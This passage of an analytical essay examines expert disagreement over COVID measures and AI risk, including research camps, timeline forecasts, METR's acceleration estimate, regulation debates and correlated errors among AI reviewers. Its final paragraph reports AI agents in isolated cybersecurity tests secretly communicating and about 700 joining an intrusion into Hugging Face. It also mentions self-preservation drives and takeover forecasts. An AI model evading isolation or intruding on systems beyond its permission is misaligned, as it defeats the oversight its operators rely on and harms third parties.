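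Judging precautions by their expense and the harm they might do would have worked best. Opening windows and moving classes outdoors cost little and would have done little harm if the physicists had been wrong, so the WHO could have recommended both in April 2020 while the argument continued. This test helps less with the other measures the aerosol account implied. If the virus was airborne, hospital staff needed high-grade masks, but these were scarce everywhere that spring, and giving them to all staff might have left none for the riskiest wards. The test also doesn't settle the argument over lockdown, because a circuit-breaker and a policy of letting the virus spread both had serious drawbacks. It does suggest adopting the inexpensive, low-risk parts of the Great Barrington Declaration, such as frequent tests for care-home staff, and leaving the rest.

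Finally, officials could have compared the harm that waiting might do. Infections grow exponentially, so a delayed lockdown starts when more people are infected and probably has to last longer. That was a good reason to act in September 2020. But if officials had always followed this reasoning, they would have locked down again in December 2021, when the Omicron variant was spreading. Official modellers published scenarios in which deaths in England peaked at between 600 and 6,000 a day without tighter restrictions. Ministers declined to tighten them, and average daily deaths stayed below 300. Hallett still thinks the governments took a risk, because the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

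## Expert disagreement over AI risk and its effect on policy

Governments now face a choice over artificial intelligence much like the one British ministers faced in September 2020. Experts disagree about how bad things will get, and waiting for them to agree may do harm. AI researchers also disagree about which harms matter. Those in AI safety mostly work on keeping powerful systems under human control, and many fear a catastrophe, while those in AI ethics mostly study harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs, credit or policing.

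The two groups clashed publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some ethics researchers attacked it for focusing on speculative dangers instead of the harm companies were already causing people.

### How separate are the two camps?

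Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics in the proceedings of twelve conferences and classified each author by the keywords in their papers. In the co-author network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about half if researchers had picked partners at random, which suggests the divide is real.

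However, 51% of the authors in the network were "mixed", meaning neither purely safety nor purely ethics researchers, and the headline figure of 83.1% seems to ignore them. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own camp. These two figures combine to give exactly 83.1% if the count excludes collaborations with mixed authors. The mixed category is broad, though, since it would include someone with nine safety papers and one paper that uses a single ethics keyword. The camps are probably less separate than the headline figure implies but more separate than the share of mixed authors implies.

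Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide. Their better evidence is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

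Separation between research groups could be useful, because groups that rarely work together are less likely to copy each other's mistakes. But it only helps if the groups study the same question. For example, a study of biased hiring software can't reveal an error in an estimate of the chance that a future AI will escape human control.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the camps are partly a caricature. Both camps blame competition between companies for much of the danger, want regulation, and support many of the same policies. They disagree about how likely AI is to get out of control, and whether to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future generations, or those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Treating everyone as a member of one camp also hides "surprising validators", people whose support for a view is persuasive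 because it is unexpected.

Experts hold more than two positions. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should pursue several specific goals rather than the shared goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can. They think the term creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who mean different things by it.

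Their best historical example is deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Researchers neglected it for decades, partly because of gatekeeping against unpopular research programmes. The field had converged too early, and a stubborn minority corrected the mistake. Most of the field has since converged on the minority's method, and it has much better evidence for that method than it had for the old consensus.

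### Why AI experts differ about catastrophe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey with 111 responses from 1,090 people invited, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters, one in which AI is a tool without goals of its own that people can always switch off, and another in which it is an agent that may develop drives such as self-preservation. The clusters are loose. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

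Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the safety literature. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

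Field's experiment is also evidence against the explanation. Participants read one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, and their views barely changed whichever they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but forecasters' views had changed little more after months of argument in the forecasting tournament. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the work.

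*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, used language models to break down arguments about AI on a popular podcast. On extinction, the two sides differed mainly about whether complex systems do what their designers intend or develop behaviour that nobody designed. They did not differ significantly about moral values. This finding matches Field's clusters well. It is also consistent with Bristow and colleagues, because a dispute between people who fear extinction and people who don't is different from one about whether extinction should take priority over discrimination. The finding is encouraging because experiments can test whether AI systems develop drives that nobody intended, but can't settle a clash of values.

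### From common ground to a new dispute

People who expect AI to transform society disagree most sharply about how fast it will happen. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that change would be slower in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually because people and organisations took time to adapt.

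At a workshop in July 2025, members of both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They published their points of agreement that November in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values and intentions, and that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that whistleblowers needed better protection. They thought "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything as well as top humans, would probably not arrive before 2029.

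The agreement about dates lasted a year. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

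Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the other view on the same day in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think institutions will determine how soon it changes people's lives. For example, an AI might design a drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years. They want to ask how to make the trials faster, a question they think both technology enthusiasts and defenders of the status quo neglect. They also think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake of assuming that a sufficiently capable AI will overcome such obstacles.

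The two groups also interpret the evidence on automated research differently. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its slower progress on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. This is a far better crux than those in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, because Kapoor and colleagues have committed to a test, and the AI Futures Project will have been wrong if companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027.

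### Common evidence or common assumptions?

Six forecasters may agree because they have learned the same fact or because they share the same mistake. The group's earlier forecasts help to distinguish between these explanations.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 from three members |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 from the same three |
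| April 2026 | AI that can replace human programmers | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gives even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All six think it likely in 2027 |

The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the forecasters clearly moved their dates both earlier and later. They also checked their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. A group protecting a doctrine wouldn't check and revise its forecasts this way. But a method whose forecasts shift by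 years, first one way and then the other, can't be very reliable.

The shift in November came mainly from one report. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR found a combined score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed.

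Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had progressed about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) for a speed-up of 1.9. If the true speed-up were 1.1, the result would be 1.08, which is hardly an acceleration, and if it were 2.9, the result would be 2.5. Outsiders can't easily narrow this range. METR argued that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence.

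The forecasters had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. One of their new forecasts still uses that model, but keeps only the simulated futures that fit METR's estimate, so it relies on the cases that were least likely under the model.

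They also tried several simpler methods, all of which gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028. One method extends the recent pace of progress, another extends workers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and a third uses a graph that Anthropic published about its own automation. The agreement between these methods is weaker confirmation than it seems, because an error in what is known about Anthropic could affect several of them at once.

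Other forecasters relied on the same source. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people reconsidered their forecasts after METR's report. The people whose new views he covers include the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expected superintelligence by 2030. There were also many sceptics. If the report is badly wrong, it will have misled everyone who relied on it.

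Forecasters have relied on METR for some time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that they had built their original model around METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, and that this approach had "huge weaknesses". In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had used the same measure to conclude that progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate. Forecasters also compare their forecasts with each other's. In the discussion thread *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one commenter said whether their own forecasts were closer to Eli Lifland's or Daniel Kokotajlo's, then changed the answer after thinking harder.

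One way to tell whether people agree because of shared evidence or shared assumptions is to check what they believed before the evidence arrived. By that test, evidence explains much of the agreement of November 2026, since in August Kokotajlo had still forecast a noticeably later date. The step from test scores to replacing human researchers depends more on assumptions, since Kapoor and colleagues still doubt it. A second team measuring progress at a different company, with different tests, would add more evidence than another dozen forecasters reading METR's report.

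The joint statement of 2025 may also contain a shared mistake. Both sides agreed that, before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts would hold it back. If METR is right that the pace of progress nearly doubled, mostly because of AI, this prediction was probably too cautious. Agreement between opponents is usually reassuring, but both can be wrong when they rely on the same argument, as they did here about bottlenecks.

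### Does disagreement hold up regulation?

*ai risks* (2023), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argued that contradictory demands from rival factions were undermining society's ability to deal with AI. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) seek to turn polarised debates into concrete strategies. It is harder to show that disputes between researchers have blocked a law.

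Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry more about how people use expert disagreement than about the disagreement itself. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that governments will neglect some risks if they insist on strong evidence before regulating. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and AI companies could do the same. The paper proposes that governments first regulate to produce evidence, and it lists 15 goals for laws that would make AI risks easier to identify and study.

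Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defend evidence-based policy in their *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They want laws to reflect scientific understanding instead of hype. They also want laws to speed up the production of evidence, so the two papers recommend much the same first step. The remaining dispute is over how far governments should go while the evidence is missing.

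Casper and his co-authors are right that a high standard of proof favours whoever profits from waiting. Their comparison with tobacco is weaker, because the tobacco companies already had evidence of harm and obscured it, whereas much of the evidence about future AI doesn't exist yet, so an honest person can ask for more. One practical test of such a demand is whether the person making it helps to produce the evidence. A company that asks for proof while keeping its incident records secret would fail this test, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan pass it, since they are paying for experiments that could prove them wrong.

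The demand for evidence helped delay AI regulation in California by a year, though industry lobbying also played a part. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. He asked a group of academics for advice, and Bommasani was one of the main writers of their report. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. SB 53 produces some of the evidence both papers call for, which seems worth a year's delay if AI advances slowly, but not if it advances as fast as the AI Futures Project predicts.

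*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

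Sacks has a point about some of the plan. Risk assessments and outside tests cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, so Anthropic could gain an advantage over smaller rivals. But the waiting period would mainly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. At 1.9 times the old pace, a company that waited 60 to 90 days would lose about as much progress as it used to make in four to six months. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't run an AI company, had also endorsed independent audits in 2025. A measure is less likely to be a trick when people with opposing views and different interests support it. The joint statement shows no such support for the power to block training, so Sacks's suspicion is harder to dismiss on that point.

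Others think Amodei's plan is too mild. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, while Amodei opposes a general pause. These disagreements are mainly about who would write the rules, whom they would burden and how much risk is tolerable, not whether AI is advancing, so another study of AI progress wouldn't resolve them. Governments could adopt the measures the researchers agree on, such as audits and incident reports, while the argument over a pause continues.

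### How expert panels handle dissent

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads it, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Its authors include Casper, Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan, so people who disagree about policy have worked on the same summary of the science. The report has a section on bias, and several of its authors study such harms, so Roytburg and Miller are unfair to accuse it of largely neglecting bias and fairness.

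The report describes disagreement in words. It says that some experts think humans losing control of AI is implausible, others think it likely, and others consider it moderately unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is better than the IPCC's 2007 decision to leave fast ice loss out of its headline range. But a minister who reads "some experts" can't tell whether that means two people or half the field, or which assumption divides them. The IPCC's later practice of publishing a separate low-confidence range, with its reasons, would be more useful.

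The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" behind the argument over evidence-based policy. Governments that act early may impose unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait, they may be unprepared. A panel can't resolve this dilemma, but it can help by stating which observations would justify stronger action, so that ministers don't have to renegotiate the standard of proof after each new result.

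In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel publishes an annual summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The membership rules reduce the influence of any one country or company. They do less to limit the influence of shared training and data, since a Brazilian and a Korean computer scientist may have read the same papers and may both rely on data from METR. The rules also do not ensure that readers of the summary will learn a minority's reasons for disagreeing.

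### When AI systems do the research

AI systems increasingly write papers, run experiments and review other work, and some will study the risks of AI. A thousand AI reviewers could agree because they are copies of one model. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agents with different names may still share models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence.

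Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, two models guessing at random would match in a third of such cases. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Those models are now old, but the pattern is worrying because it suggests that better models won't automatically be more independent. Adding such models to a review panel would then improve it very little, as with human experts whose errors are correlated.

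Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found a related problem when they repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Across ten attempts, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked a hundred times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Euclid's proof is correct, so this is narrowness rather than a shared error. It still matters for research because models that always try the same approach will get stuck in the same places.

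Developers may add to the problem when they train a model. People who label training data often disagree, for instance over whether a message is hateful, and developers commonly keep only the majority's answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, point out that this discards the views of people who may know most about the subject. They add that systems built this way may not all make the same mistakes, because each may reflect a different majority. Mixing models would then help, provided their developers had consulted different people.

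Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that varied teams of AI agents will make deeper discoveries than a single superintelligent system, because they search more widely and are slower to settle on a bad answer. The idea is plausible, but they rely on two weak pieces of evidence, Hong and Page's theorem and the stomach-ulcer story, and don't mention the theorem's flaws or historians' doubts about the story. Singer himself co-wrote the simulations in which experts sometimes beat a random group.

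Törnberg's proposals are more practical. Journals run for AI researchers should choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the others', as good human committees do. Recording which model produced each judgement would let people look for correlated errors afterwards. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using different model families will help less than one might hope, so these records matter more. If reviewers from three companies keep approving the same kind of bad paper, somebody can notice and bring in a human or a different method.

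These safeguards also require agents to stay apart when told to. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. According to Törnberg, they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face to get information about the tests. Anyone who relies on separate AI reviewers therefore needs to check that the reviewers did not communicate, because agents that confer in secret can submit judgements that look independent.
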